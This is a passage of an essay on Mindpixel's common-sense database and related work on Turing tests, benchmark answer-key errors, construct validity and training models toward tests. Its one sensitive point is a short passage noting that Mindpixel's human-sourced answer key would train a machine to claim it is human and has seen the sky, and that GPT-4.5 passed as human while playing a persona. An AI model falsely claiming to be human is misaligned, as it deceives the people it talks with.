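Yudkowsky raised a problem that remains even if the yes-rates are perfectly accurate. More than 20 people would confirm that Christianity is the one true religion, and he thought more than 20 would say the same of Judaism, Hinduism and Zoroastrianism, yet hardly anyone believes all four. Pooled answers can therefore form a set of beliefs that no single person would hold. He called the point pedantic and accepted McKinstry's claim that any contradictions in GAC were real contradictions in people.

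The consensus rule that McKinstry described to Bradbury handles this example. A consistent person says yes to at most one of the four religions, so the four yes-rates add up to at most 100%, and no more than one can exceed half.

But a simple majority is not always enough. Suppose three friends are planning a picnic. Ann expects the day to be warm and dry, Ben expects warm and wet, and Carla expects cold and dry. Two of the three say it will be warm, and two say it will be dry, but only Ann says it will be both, so the majority would reject that combination. The majority answers contradict each other even though each friend is consistent.

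A higher threshold makes such contradictions rarer. If *k* statements cannot all be true, every consistent person rejects at least one of them, so the average yes-rate across the statements is at most (*k* − 1)/*k*. With a threshold of 95%, a contradiction requires at least 20 accepted statements. McKinstry's stricter items would therefore have mostly avoided Yudkowsky's objection.

The pooled answers would still differ from a person's. If 95% of people give the accepted answer to each of 1,000 items, the average person gives a different answer to 50 of them. A machine that always gave the accepted answer would score higher than almost anyone, and by McKinstry's own rule it would differ statistically from an average person. People's departures from the accepted answers also tend to go together, since somebody who thinks that whales are fish probably thinks the same of dolphins. A separate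 yes-rate for each item doesn't record this pattern. To capture it, a collector would have to keep each contributor's answers together and compare the machine with whole sets of answers.

### What the contributors were asked

Mindpixel let its contributors decide which knowledge to include. Leitl had made about 100 contributions and considered 99% of them worthless, although he had tried. He blamed the rigid format and the site, which neither suggested topics nor divided them among contributors. He suspected that other people had done little better, but his only evidence was his own entries.

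McKinstry's message to Bradbury comes closest to an answer. He wrote that he had 40,000 ordinary people, not 40,000 PhDs, and that "You have to start somewhere." Visitors also rated one another's submissions, which could remove bad items but not add ones that nobody had thought of.

Łupkowski and Jurowska published a list of 50 items from the project, after removing items with vulgar language or serious grammatical errors, such as "Was thomas nixon born in year?" The listed items are mostly clear, and exactly half of the accepted answers are yes, as McKinstry's 1997 rules required. But the coverage is odd. Seven of the 50 items concern the sun, space or extraterrestrial life, and three are sums. None covers why someone might whisper in a library or how to tell that a guest wants to leave. Fifty screened items are weak evidence about a collection of more than a million, but this mix is roughly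 what one would expect if computer enthusiasts typed whatever came to mind.

Nobody has a list of everything that people know, so questions can't be sampled at random the way a pollster draws names from an electoral roll. The practical substitute is to divide knowledge into areas and set a quota for each, which is close to the allocation of topics that Leitl found missing. This would still leave gaps, because people rarely think to write down what is too obvious to mention, which includes much of common sense.

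### How far people agree on the answers

Łupkowski and Jurowska used the 50 items to study reliability. They recruited 263 people through social media and internet forums. Of these, 137 answered yes or no to each item. The other 126 acted as judges. They saw each item with its accepted answer, presented as a computer program's, and rated how far they agreed with that answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

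The measure of agreement was *Fleiss' kappa*, which is (*P* − *Pₑ*)/(1 − *Pₑ*). *P* is how often two people give the same response to an item, and *Pₑ* is how often they would do so by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.79 among the people who answered and only 0.05 among the judges.

If yes and no were about equally common among the answers, two people would agree by chance on 50% of items, and a kappa of 0.79 means that they agreed on about 90%. That would happen if about 94% of people gave the majority answer to a typical item. This supports McKinstry's assumption that such items are easy for people to answer, at least once someone has removed the garbled ones.

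Łupkowski and Jurowska conclude from the other figure that judging the answers is hard. The judges' comments do show some difficulty. One judge, asked to assess the answer that Napoleon is dead, objected, "My roommate's cat is called Napoleon, and it is all well." Another wanted to look up SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, before assessing an answer about it.

But a kappa of 0.05 probably exaggerates the disagreement. The judges saw only accepted answers, so they had little reason to use the far end of the scale. If each judge had chosen 1 for a random 90% of the items and 2 for the rest, two judges would have matched 82% of the time. That is the rate expected by chance, so kappa would have been 0. Kappa also gives the same weight to a disagreement between 1 and 2 as to one between 1 and 5. The judges also differed from the people who answered. They were nine years older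 on average, and 83% were women, compared with 40% of those who answered.

For training, the first group matters more, because a program can compare a machine's answers with the stored ones without judges. The comment about the cat also applies to the stored answers. People in the first group may have thought of other Napoleons, but the form gave them no room to mention them. They agreed because they could guess which Napoleon the question was about, and that kind of guessing is part of common sense.

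### Wrong answers in the key

The right answer is more difficult to establish for harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions released in 2025, shows how errors can get into the answer key. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describe how they selected questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Experts could submit a question only if leading AI models failed to give the author's answer (for multiple-choice questions, one model was allowed to give that answer). The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed this filter and went to human reviewers.

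The filter selects for difficult questions, but it also selects for wrong answer keys, since a model that answers correctly will fail to match a wrong key. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and the models matched none of them, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter, or 27%. Reviewers then had to catch these errors, but the organisers did not expect them to verify each solution in full.

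According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers removed all correctly reported errors after a public bug hunt that ended in March 2025, but many errors remained. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, combined human review with AI analysis and judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading in light of published research.

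The organisers' own estimates are lower. They had students from leading American universities work through samples of 200 questions, and they estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the whole public set. For a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, their estimate is about 18%. That rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to make a question count as disputed, so part of the gap between the two audits comes from their different rules for counting disputed questions.

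In *HLE-Verified*, the most thorough audit, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 668 of the 2,500 questions sound as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 had wrong answer keys. Models scored roughly 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Dividing the first rise by the second suggests that about a quarter of the questions had such a change. Human experts made the final decisions, but Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find and repair errors, which might have tilted some of the new keys towards answers that models tend to give.

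If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a machine that was always right would score about 85%. Wrong answers in the key do more damage in a fitness test, because they reward candidates that make the same mistakes. McKinstry avoided most of this problem by asking easy questions and defining the right answer as whatever people say, but this meant his test could not be used to distinguish an expert from anyone else.

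### What the score stands for

Even a test with a flawless answer key may measure something other than what its name suggests. Yudkowsky told McKinstry that lots of measurements would not make GAC science without a hypothesis about minds, a prediction that followed from it, and a test of that prediction. Psychologists check construct validity in much the same way. If a score reflects common sense, systems with higher scores should do better on other tasks that need common sense, and by more than their general ability would explain.

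Few builders of modern benchmarks go that far. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers, selected from 46,114 at six leading conferences, that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts answered a set of questions about each paper. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. These percentages are approximate because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

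Sampling was often poor as well. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger ones. Mindpixel's choice of items had the same weakness. But it was ahead of most of these benchmarks in its use of human answers, which made up its entire key, while only 32.4% of the papers compared models with people.

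Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran the kind of check that Yudkowsky asked for. They tested 23 models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks. In one of these, HellaSwag, models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In another, WinoGrande, they work out what an ambiguous word refers to. The researchers also tested the models on eight other tasks that should draw on common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request.

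The benchmarks predicted some of these well. Models' rankings on WinoGrande correlated at 0.88 with their rankings on a test of what characters in a story wrongly believe (1 would mean identical rankings). But larger and generally better models tend to do well on everything. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on three tests unrelated to common sense, none of the correlations remained statistically significant.

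With only 23 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a second analysis suggests there may be one. Gevers and Daelemans predicted the scores of each model family from the other five. Adding the commonsense scores clearly improved the predictions for two of the eight tests, the one on false beliefs and one on whether a sequence of physical events is possible. For the false-belief test, the improved predictions accounted for 48% of the variation in accuracy, whereas predictions from size and control scores alone were worse than guessing the average. Gains on the other tests were smaller or inconsistent, and for two of them every prediction was worse than guessing the average.

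They also tried revised versions of the four benchmarks, with filtered or reworded items, and found no overall improvement in the predictions. Fixing the items makes a test's measurements more accurate, but the test may still measure the wrong thing. Someone in McKinstry's position might not mind if a commonsense score mostly tracked general ability, since that was his goal. But he would need evidence that the score still tracks general ability when systems train on the test, and comparing finished models cannot provide it.

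### A graded test of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a graded test that treats knowledge as one of ten abilities, each worth 10 points. A score of 100 means artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

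| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores predate the models of 2026, but they are directly relevant to McKinstry's plan. Most Mindpixel items would fall under general knowledge, where GPT-4 had 8 of the 10 points even though its total was only 27. GPT-5's total was more than twice as high, but general knowledge contributed only one point of the increase, so someone who tracked progress with a test of knowledge alone would have missed nearly all of it.

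A knowledge test is a better indicator of general intelligence in people than in machines, because people who know a lot also tend to reason and remember well. Psychologists found this pattern in humans, and it need not hold for a machine that has read far more than anyone and cannot store a new memory. So a collection like Mindpixel could be a sound measure of what people know but a poor measure of a machine's general intelligence.

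The ten-part test could not easily replace Mindpixel as a training target. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". It specifies tasks, and a person has to check whether the system can do them. McKinstry designed the MIST to avoid the kind of delay that human checking causes.

Critics have also questioned how the test combines its scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the test a big improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to its equal weights. A system that cannot retain anything new loses only 10 points, and Reynolds doubts that it counts as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is a plain average, so strength in one area makes up for a complete lack of ability in another. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores and taken the tenth root, GPT-5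 would have scored 0.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the test with fixing its ten areas in advance, which stops a developer from passing by choosing favourable ones. But it notes that the test is broad in the sense that it covers many areas. The test does not require a system to cope with conditions unlike those it has met before.

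## Can a machine learn human answers without living a human life?

A test is useless as a training target if no machine can learn the answers. "Mind as Space" was a reply to the cognitive scientist Robert French, who argued that machines can't learn to answer some questions because people answer them from a lifetime of having a body and living among other people. McKinstry considered this the most important recent criticism of Turing's idea.

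### Flugly

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepted that a machine able to pass Turing's test would be intelligent, but denied that anything could pass it without having experienced the world as people do. Over the years, people build up a vast network of associations between concepts, most of which they never notice. French called a question *subcognitive* if its answer reveals something about this network.

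His first example came from laboratory psychology. People recognise "butter" as a word faster after reading "bread" than after reading "dog". An interrogator could measure these recognition times in a group of volunteers the day before a Turing test, then give both candidates the same words and see whose times were closer to the volunteers'.

French's better-known examples need only typed ratings. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he expected most people to find the made-up name "Flugly" awful for a glamorous film star, good for an accountant in a W. C. Fields comedy and perfectly suitable for a child's teddy bear. He attributed the difference to the words the name brings to mind. "Flugly" sounds a little like "fluffy" and "cuddly", which suit a bear. It also contains "ugly", but next to a child's toy that suggests the Ugly Duckling, whom people like. Nothing about a film star softens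 "ugly" in the same way. The name suits the accountant because readers can imagine Fields, a famously cantankerous comedian, saying it.

French thought "Flugblogs", a word found in no dictionary, would be a terrible name for a breakfast cereal but a decent one for air-filled bags that people strap to their feet to walk across a swamp. Rating questions can also use ordinary words, as in "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" or "Rate banana splits as medicine".

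French argued that polling people and programming their answers into the machine would not be enough. The number of possible made-up words is practically unlimited, so an interrogator can always invent one that the pollsters missed.

In the 2000 paper he added questions that test for a body. Press your palms together, fold down only the two middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, and try to separate the other pairs of fingertips one at a time. The ring fingers will not part. Does a mouthful of cola feel more like cold soup in the mouth or like a foot waking up after being asleep? Everyone French asked chose the foot. (A machine could now get the first of these right by having read French's paper, but he could go on inventing new ones.)

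To run the test, the interrogator polls a large sample of people and compiles their answers into a profile. She then asks both candidates the same questions and decides that the one whose answers are closer to the profile is the human.

That last step helps machines more than French seems to have realised. Suppose people's ratings of some name average 4, with a standard deviation of 2. The average squared distance between a person's rating and the profile is then 2², or 4. If a machine answers 5, its squared distance is only 1. Over a long list of questions, the interrogator will usually mistake the machine for the human if its typical error is smaller than the spread among people. She could look for answers that are suspiciously average, but the machine's maker could add some random variation. She would then have to compare the machine with whole sets of answers from individual people. So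 French's argument works only if a bodiless machine's errors are large compared with the differences between people.

### Approximating a life with statements

McKinstry agreed with French that passing a rigorous Turing test takes a lifetime of human experience, but he thought a machine could get that experience second-hand from a "propositional approximation" collected from the public.

The finished chapter turns French's questions into yes/no statements. McKinstry would ask people whether bread is more related to butter than to floor, instead of timing how quickly they recognise "butter". Reaction times are noisy, and he thought it unfair to demand human delays from a much faster machine. Mindpixel's contributors also voted on French's example. Only 4% said "Flugly" was a good surname for an actress, so French's guess about the film star was right.

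McKinstry could not answer French's point about the endless supply of new words by polling. He relied instead on treating statements as points in space, so that the truth of a new statement could be estimated from its neighbours. He planned to hold back a tenth of the items to check that the system had not just memorised the rest.

It is hard to say which statements are neighbours. "Flugly" and "Flugblogs" are close in spelling, yet French expected people to react to them quite differently. "Flugly" sounds like both "ugly" and "cuddly", and which resemblance matters depends on whether the name is for an actress or a bear. McKinstry relied on artificial evolution to find the right measure of distance. This was reasonable to try, but nobody had run the evolutionary process that was meant to solve the hardest part of French's problem.

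McKinstry was more definite about the number of dimensions, which he put at seven. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller had estimated that people can hold about seven chunks of information in short-term memory. McKinstry pointed out that a sphere of radius 1 has the largest surface area in seven dimensions, and he suggested that evolution had given the mind this shape to maximise its surface. But the number of dimensions that gives the largest surface area depends on the radius. For a sphere of radius 2 it is 26, and the theory doesn't specify the radius of a mind.

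McKinstry partly conceded the point on questions about the body. He wanted to connect the trained system to a real or simulated robot, which would learn its own limits by trial and error, with a substitute for pain when it tried to bend an arm the wrong way. His claim that the system could do without a body therefore applied better to the associations behind "Flugly" than to the experiment with the fingers.

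### Turney's program

People had already recorded a great deal of their experience on hundreds of millions of web pages, without being asked. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, used these pages to challenge French. Turney, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, agreed that the Turing test demands a specifically human kind of intelligence, but he rejected French's claim that a computer needs a body to give human answers to subcognitive questions.

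His program, PMI-IR, measures how strongly two words are associated by how often they occur together. The measure, *pointwise mutual information*, is

log₂ [ p(*a* and *b*) / (p(*a*) · p(*b*)) ]

where p(*a*) is the probability that a page contains the word *a*. If two words turn up independently of each other, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The more they keep each other's company, the higher the value.

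Turney built the program to find synonyms. One question asks which of four words is closest in meaning to "levied": "imposed", "believed", "requested" or "correlated". Since "levied" is the same in all four comparisons, its own probability can't affect the ranking. The logarithm can't either, so the program can simply calculate the following for each option:

p("levied" and option) / p(option)

It gets both numbers from AltaVista, a search engine that indexed about 350 million English pages. It counts two words as occurring together if they are within ten words of each other. Turney also excluded pages with "not" near either word, because opposites tend to appear together too. That left 1,147,535 pages with "imposed", and 2,299 of them, or about 0.2%, had "levied" nearby. The runner-up was "believed", which had "levied" nearby on 80 of 2,246,982 pages. The share for "imposed" is about 56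 times as high, so the program correctly chose "imposed".

PMI-IR answered 59 of 80 synonym questions correctly (73.75%) on the Test of English as a Foreign Language. A large sample of applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5% on the same questions. PMI-IR also answered 37 of 50 questions correctly (74%) from another collection for learners of English. Those questions put the word in a sentence, and the program added one other word from the sentence to its search. For "tap" in a sentence about maple syrup, it added "syrup", which helps "drain" score higher than "knock".

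Turney reasoned that people judge an unfamiliar name like "Flugly" by similar names they know. He searched for words made up of "Flu" and up to five more letters, and counted how often they appeared near "actress", "accountant" or "bear". To narrow the context, he also required the page to contain "glamorous", "movie" or "teddy". He then rescaled the results to French's scale, so that the lowest share became 1 and the highest became 10.

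| Flugly as a name for | Pages with both context words | Of these, with a "Flu…" word nearby | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a glamorous actress | 12,216 | 1 | 0.008% | 1 |
| an accountant in a film | 21,682 | 4 | 0.018% | 2 |
| a teddy bear | 508,833 | 421 | 0.083% | 10 |

The order matches French's. Many of the 421 bears were probably called Fluffy. If so, the program found one of the associations French used to explain the answer.

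The table is weak evidence, though. The scaling would have produced a 1 and a 10 whatever the counts were, and three names in random order would match French's ranking one time in six. The actress's rating rested on a single page, which Turney checked. It described an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board, and the word near "actress" was "Fluid". Two more such pages would have put the actress above the accountant.

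He got plausible rankings on other questions. Coconut shells scored 10 as musical instruments, radios 4 and banana peels 1. Freshly baked bread and newly cut grass both scored 10 for smell, and the ocean scored 7. A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each scored 5, but only because the program gave a 5 to anything that no page connected with "nice" or "bad".

Turney acknowledged other weaknesses. He checked whether the ratings were human-like only with an informal survey, and he wrote the search queries himself, so his own associations may have shaped them. To limit their influence, he fixed each query in advance and allowed himself one try. He argued that a first attempt needed only to show that a machine without a body could give human-like answers.

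### John as a name for a mother

French replied within weeks. In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) tried the program on new questions, and it did very badly. When 26 students at an Oregon university rated lawyers as various things, they found lawyers most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. PMI-IR gave its lowest scores to slimeballs (1.06) and bastards (1.15), about the same as kangaroos (1.17).

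They then had the program rate ten men's names and ten women's names, first for a father and then for a mother. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.99, and the program rated "John" the best name for a mother. Pages that mention fathers usually mention mothers too, and the program had no way to use the fact that mothers are women.

They also criticized the success on "Flugly". Turney had cut the name to its first three letters, "Flu", which removed "ugly", the part that makes it wrong for an actress. "Fluviana" would have got exactly the same score, although an actress might do well with that name.

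French and Labiouse had a good explanation for why the program could still find synonyms. Writers avoid repeating a word, so someone describing a blunder soon calls it a mistake or a slip, and the synonyms end up close together in the text. "Banana split" and "medicine" hardly ever appear together, but people can still rate a banana split as medicine because they remember things like eating ice cream after having their tonsils out.

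This is decisive against PMI-IR, but French and Labiouse also thought that more sophisticated use of word co-occurrence would most likely never succeed. The example of the mothers does not support that. Anyone who reads a few novels can learn from the text alone that mothers are women, since writers call them "she" and give them names like Mary. PMI-IR missed this because it only counted which words were near each other. A network that learns to predict the next word has to do better, because training penalizes it each time it gives "John" a high probability after "his mother's name was".

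Their last argument would apply to any program. A well-informed interrogator could try her questions on the machine before the test and keep only those it didn't answer like a human. A single such question would be enough to unmask it. This is a sensible way to catch a machine, but it doesn't measure well how human its answers are. If she did the same with a person, keeping only the questions on which he disagreed with most people, he would look strange too. For a fair comparison, the interrogator has to fix her questions before anyone sees either candidate's answers.

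### Training on ten million choices

The closest modern trial of McKinstry's idea is Centaur, a language model adjusted to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. They assembled a dataset called Psych-101, with more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. Mindpixel was almost as large, with nearly 10 million answers from almost 50,000 people, according to McKinstry's chapter.

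Binz and colleagues wrote out each experiment in plain English, including the instructions and the participant's choices in order. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to give a higher probability to the choices people had made. Training therefore minimized the cross-entropy on individual human answers, one of the measures that would have suited Mindpixel.

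The researchers first tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of training. It predicted their choices better than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment better than the specialised models psychologists had designed for the task. The researchers then changed the tasks, replacing a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets and using a gambling game with three options when similar games in training had only two. They also tested Centaur on logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover. It still predicted people's responses better than the original Llama did.

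This is good evidence for one of McKinstry's claims. Training on records of human answers can improve predictions on new people and on somewhat different questions. It does not show that such records are enough by themselves. McKinstry meant to start with nothing, whereas Llama had already learned from an enormous amount of text, and Binz and colleagues changed only a small set of added weights.

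One of critics' two main objections comes from Wei Liu and Nai Ding. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, they replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A, but Centaur often kept giving the answers that fitted the original task. A person who had read the new instruction would have chosen A.

A model can predict people's choices well without using the instructions, because their earlier choices reveal a lot about their later ones. In many gambling games, people tend to go back to an option that has just paid out. A model that has learned this habit can do well on held-out participants even if it ignores the rules of the game. The results on the altered tasks do not rule this out, since the habit would carry over from two options to three and from spaceships to carpets. This objection is serious for McKinstry's purposes, because a system meant to answer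 any question has to respond to the question's content.

The other objection is that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and take its match with human behaviour as a sign that it works like the mind. The paper questions that inference. A tide table compiled from past records can predict high water without containing anything about the Moon's gravity, and Centaur could likewise predict choices by a method that no brain uses. Binz and colleagues do have some evidence beyond behaviour, since they found that the model's internal activity matched recordings of human brain activity better after training than before. But the two mechanisms could still be very different. The objection matters less for McKinstry's purposes than for a psychologist's,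 because he wanted a machine that answered like a person and did not mind how it did so.

### Five minutes with a judge

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than holding a conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test in the three-party form that Turing described. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The 284 participants were students at the University of California, San Diego, and paid volunteers from an online service. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine as the person half the time.

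The judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73% of the time, considerably more often than they picked the actual human. Llama 3.1 405B, a larger relative of Centaur's base model, got 56%, which did not differ statistically from chance. The baseline systems were ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. They got 23% and 21%, so the judges were not just guessing.

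Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. The prediction came true about 25 years late, when judges facing GPT-4.5 were right only 27% of the time. GPT-4.5 passed as human without any bodily experience, such as riding a bicycle or smelling bread.

French could rightly reply that this was not his test. His interrogator has a long list of questions and a profile of how people answer them, and can ask for small experiments with the fingers. The judges in San Diego had five minutes and asked whatever came to mind. Their failure to spot GPT-4.5 does not show that a well-prepared interrogator would also fail.

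But French made a stronger claim in 1990 that has not held up well. He wrote that living in the world was virtually the only way for a machine to find out how strongly people associate one concept with another. Turney's program could already recover some of these associations from text, though unreliably, and Centaur predicts human choices in tasks that it never performed as a human. People draw on bodily experience when they write about smells, toys and aching feet, and a machine can learn from that writing. French's claim still holds in part because the written record has gaps, most likely where people have never had a reason to write an answer down. Experiments are needed to measure how large these gaps are compared with the ordinary differences between people.

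### Seagulls

French's other conclusion, that the Turing test detects human intelligence "as practiced by a human being", has held up much better. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its philosophers cannot agree on a definition of flying, so they certify a machine as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail, because the test is for flying like a seagull from that island. French pointed out that the Turing test would also fail intelligent people from another culture. For general intelligence, he suggested looking at the ability to form categories, learn new concepts, adapt old ones to new surroundings and see analogies. In *Moving beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) argued that computers should interact with people and stop trying to imitate them.

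The San Diego results show that a model can seem much more human without knowing more. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, but only 36% of the time without that character. The model had the same weights and the same knowledge of subjects such as mathematics and medicine in both conditions.

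McKinstry's fitness test has this problem built into its answer key. Only 13% of Mindpixel's contributors agreed with the statement "You have never seen the sky", and only 17% agreed with "You are not human". A computer with no camera would lose marks for truthfully agreeing with both statements, so successful training would teach it to say that it was human and had seen the sky.

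## Does training toward a test improve anything outside it?

On 2 July 2001, Yudkowsky objected to McKinstry that a machine that gave every answer in Mindpixel's database correctly would be of little use if it could do nothing else. He wrote that until GAC could use its pixels "to predict new pixels", it was not AI in even the smallest sense and remained "a frozen picture".

McKinstry answered two days later that even an image file of the Mona Lisa was not quite so unthinking, because random samples of it carry information about the rest. His scheme for finding artificial thoughts would use a classifier to sift random strings. He compared this to IBM's chess computer, which sorted through millions of moves a second until it found a good one.

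This scheme would need a very accurate classifier. Suppose that one random string in a million is a sensible statement, and that the classifier wrongly accepts one garbage string in ten thousand. Out of every million strings, it would accept about a hundred garbage strings and one sensible statement. The scheme also assumes that the classifier can handle new statements, so it is not evidence of that ability.

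Predicting new pixels is also a modest goal. A network might do well on held-out items about cats and Napoleon, as the earlier sample-size bounds allow, and still be unable to plan a journey or fix a program. Yudkowsky also had this in mind when he said that GAC could not be used to evolve "good pictures in general". McKinstry needed *transfer*, which is improvement on tasks the network was not trained on. Nobody tested whether training on Mindpixel produced transfer, but researchers have since tested this with other collections of questions.

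### Using benchmarks to choose what a model reads

Developers usually filter the text they collect from the web before training a language model on it. They often choose a filter by trying several and comparing the resulting models' benchmark scores. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a team at Apple instead used the benchmarks to choose the text directly.

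Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), converts benchmark questions and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar lists. For each question, the researchers rank the documents by similarity. A document's score is its best rank for any question, so a page about sourdough can score highly by matching a single question about yeast. They then train a small classifier to predict which documents score well, run it over the whole collection and keep the top tenth of the text.

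BETR changes the text the models are trained on. The researchers did not train the models on the benchmarks' questions and answers. In one of their two text collections, they removed passages that overlapped with the test questions, and the average score fell by only 0.2 points. Leaked answers therefore can't explain much of the result.

Researchers trained more than 500 models on differently filtered text and fitted curves to the scores. They compared models trained on text chosen to match ten standard benchmarks with models trained on other text. To reach the same average score on those benchmarks, models needed 2.1 times as much computation with DCLM-Baseline, a strong filter that other researchers had built around hand-picked examples of good text, and 4.7 times as much with unfiltered text.

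The team also matched the text to one benchmark at a time, which produced narrow specialists. Each was the best model, or tied for best, on its own benchmark. The one matched to HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday scenes, got 61.5% there. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it got 28.7%, where guessing would get 25%. The model matched to MMLU got 53.0%. Five of the ten specialists had a lower average across all ten benchmarks, including their own, than a model trained on unfiltered text.

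To measure transfer, the researchers matched the text to 39 other benchmarks and tested the model on the original ten. The average score rose from 56.0% with unfiltered text to 60.9%. Matching the text to five or fewer benchmarks made little difference to the scores, but they rose steadily as the team added more.

The gain is real, but matching the training text to a test was not the only way to get it. Matching the text to the hand-picked examples behind DCLM-Baseline gave 60.2%, and matching it to a set of school mathematics problems gave 60.4%. The gain also shrank from 4.9 points to 1.7 (an average of 65.0% instead of 63.3%) when the models were trained on ten times as much text.

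Optimising for the ten standard benchmarks also led to weaker results on other tests. In the longer training runs, the model trained on text matched to those ten had the highest average on them, but scored 44.2% on the other 39, against 46.3% for the model trained on text from the hand-picked filter. The model matched to the 39 scored 46.4% on them, though its text was chosen for them. The team considered this an example of a measure losing its value once people optimise for it.

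Another reason to doubt that the method matters much for the largest models is that the best share of text to keep rose from 3% for training runs of 10²⁰ operations to 30% for runs of 10²³. If that trend continued, training on the whole collection would work best at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Someone could apply BETR to Mindpixel by ranking web pages on their similarity to its items. The BETR results suggest that this would help if the items were varied enough. But the items would only serve to select the web pages the model learns from, whereas McKinstry expected a machine to learn from the items themselves.

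### Answers that a program can check

In 2021, Google researchers trained a language model called FLAN, and a collaboration called BigScience trained one called T0, on dozens of existing benchmarks rewritten as instructions. Both groups held back whole types of task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and both models got better at those too. This was early evidence that training on a broad set of questions can improve performance on other kinds of task, but the models learned by copying correct answers.

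*Reinforcement learning with checkable answers*, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is closer to McKinstry's plan because the model has to find the answers itself. The model writes several attempts at a question, each with its reasoning and a final answer. A program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. Training makes the model more likely to write the attempts that scored above the group's average and less likely to write those that scored below it.

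In the most common version, the push for each attempt is its score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

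This method resembles McKinstry's in most respects, since people supply questions and accepted answers and a program scores the responses at machine speed. But the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and the questions have to be harder than his. A current model would answer "Are most cats furry?" correctly in all eight attempts, so it would learn nothing from that question.

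In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a question set for this kind of training. They started with about 5 million entries from educational and question-and-answer sites and kept some 230,000 questions with short answers, in subjects from physics to finance. They dropped every question that one of Google's Gemini models got right on all eight tries or wrong on all eight. They also trained a small language model to decide whether answers match, because a simple program would reject "4.9 N·m" when the stored answer is "4.9 J", although the two are equal.

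They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with four billion weights. Its score rose from 51.6% to 62.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 8.1% to 12.2% on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Alibaba's own finished version of the same model, answering without extended reasoning, scored 61.8% and 14.9%. Training on the 230,000 questions therefore improved the model about as much as a developer's usual finishing steps, which is useful but not a sign of a new kind of ability.

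### Which fields gain from which

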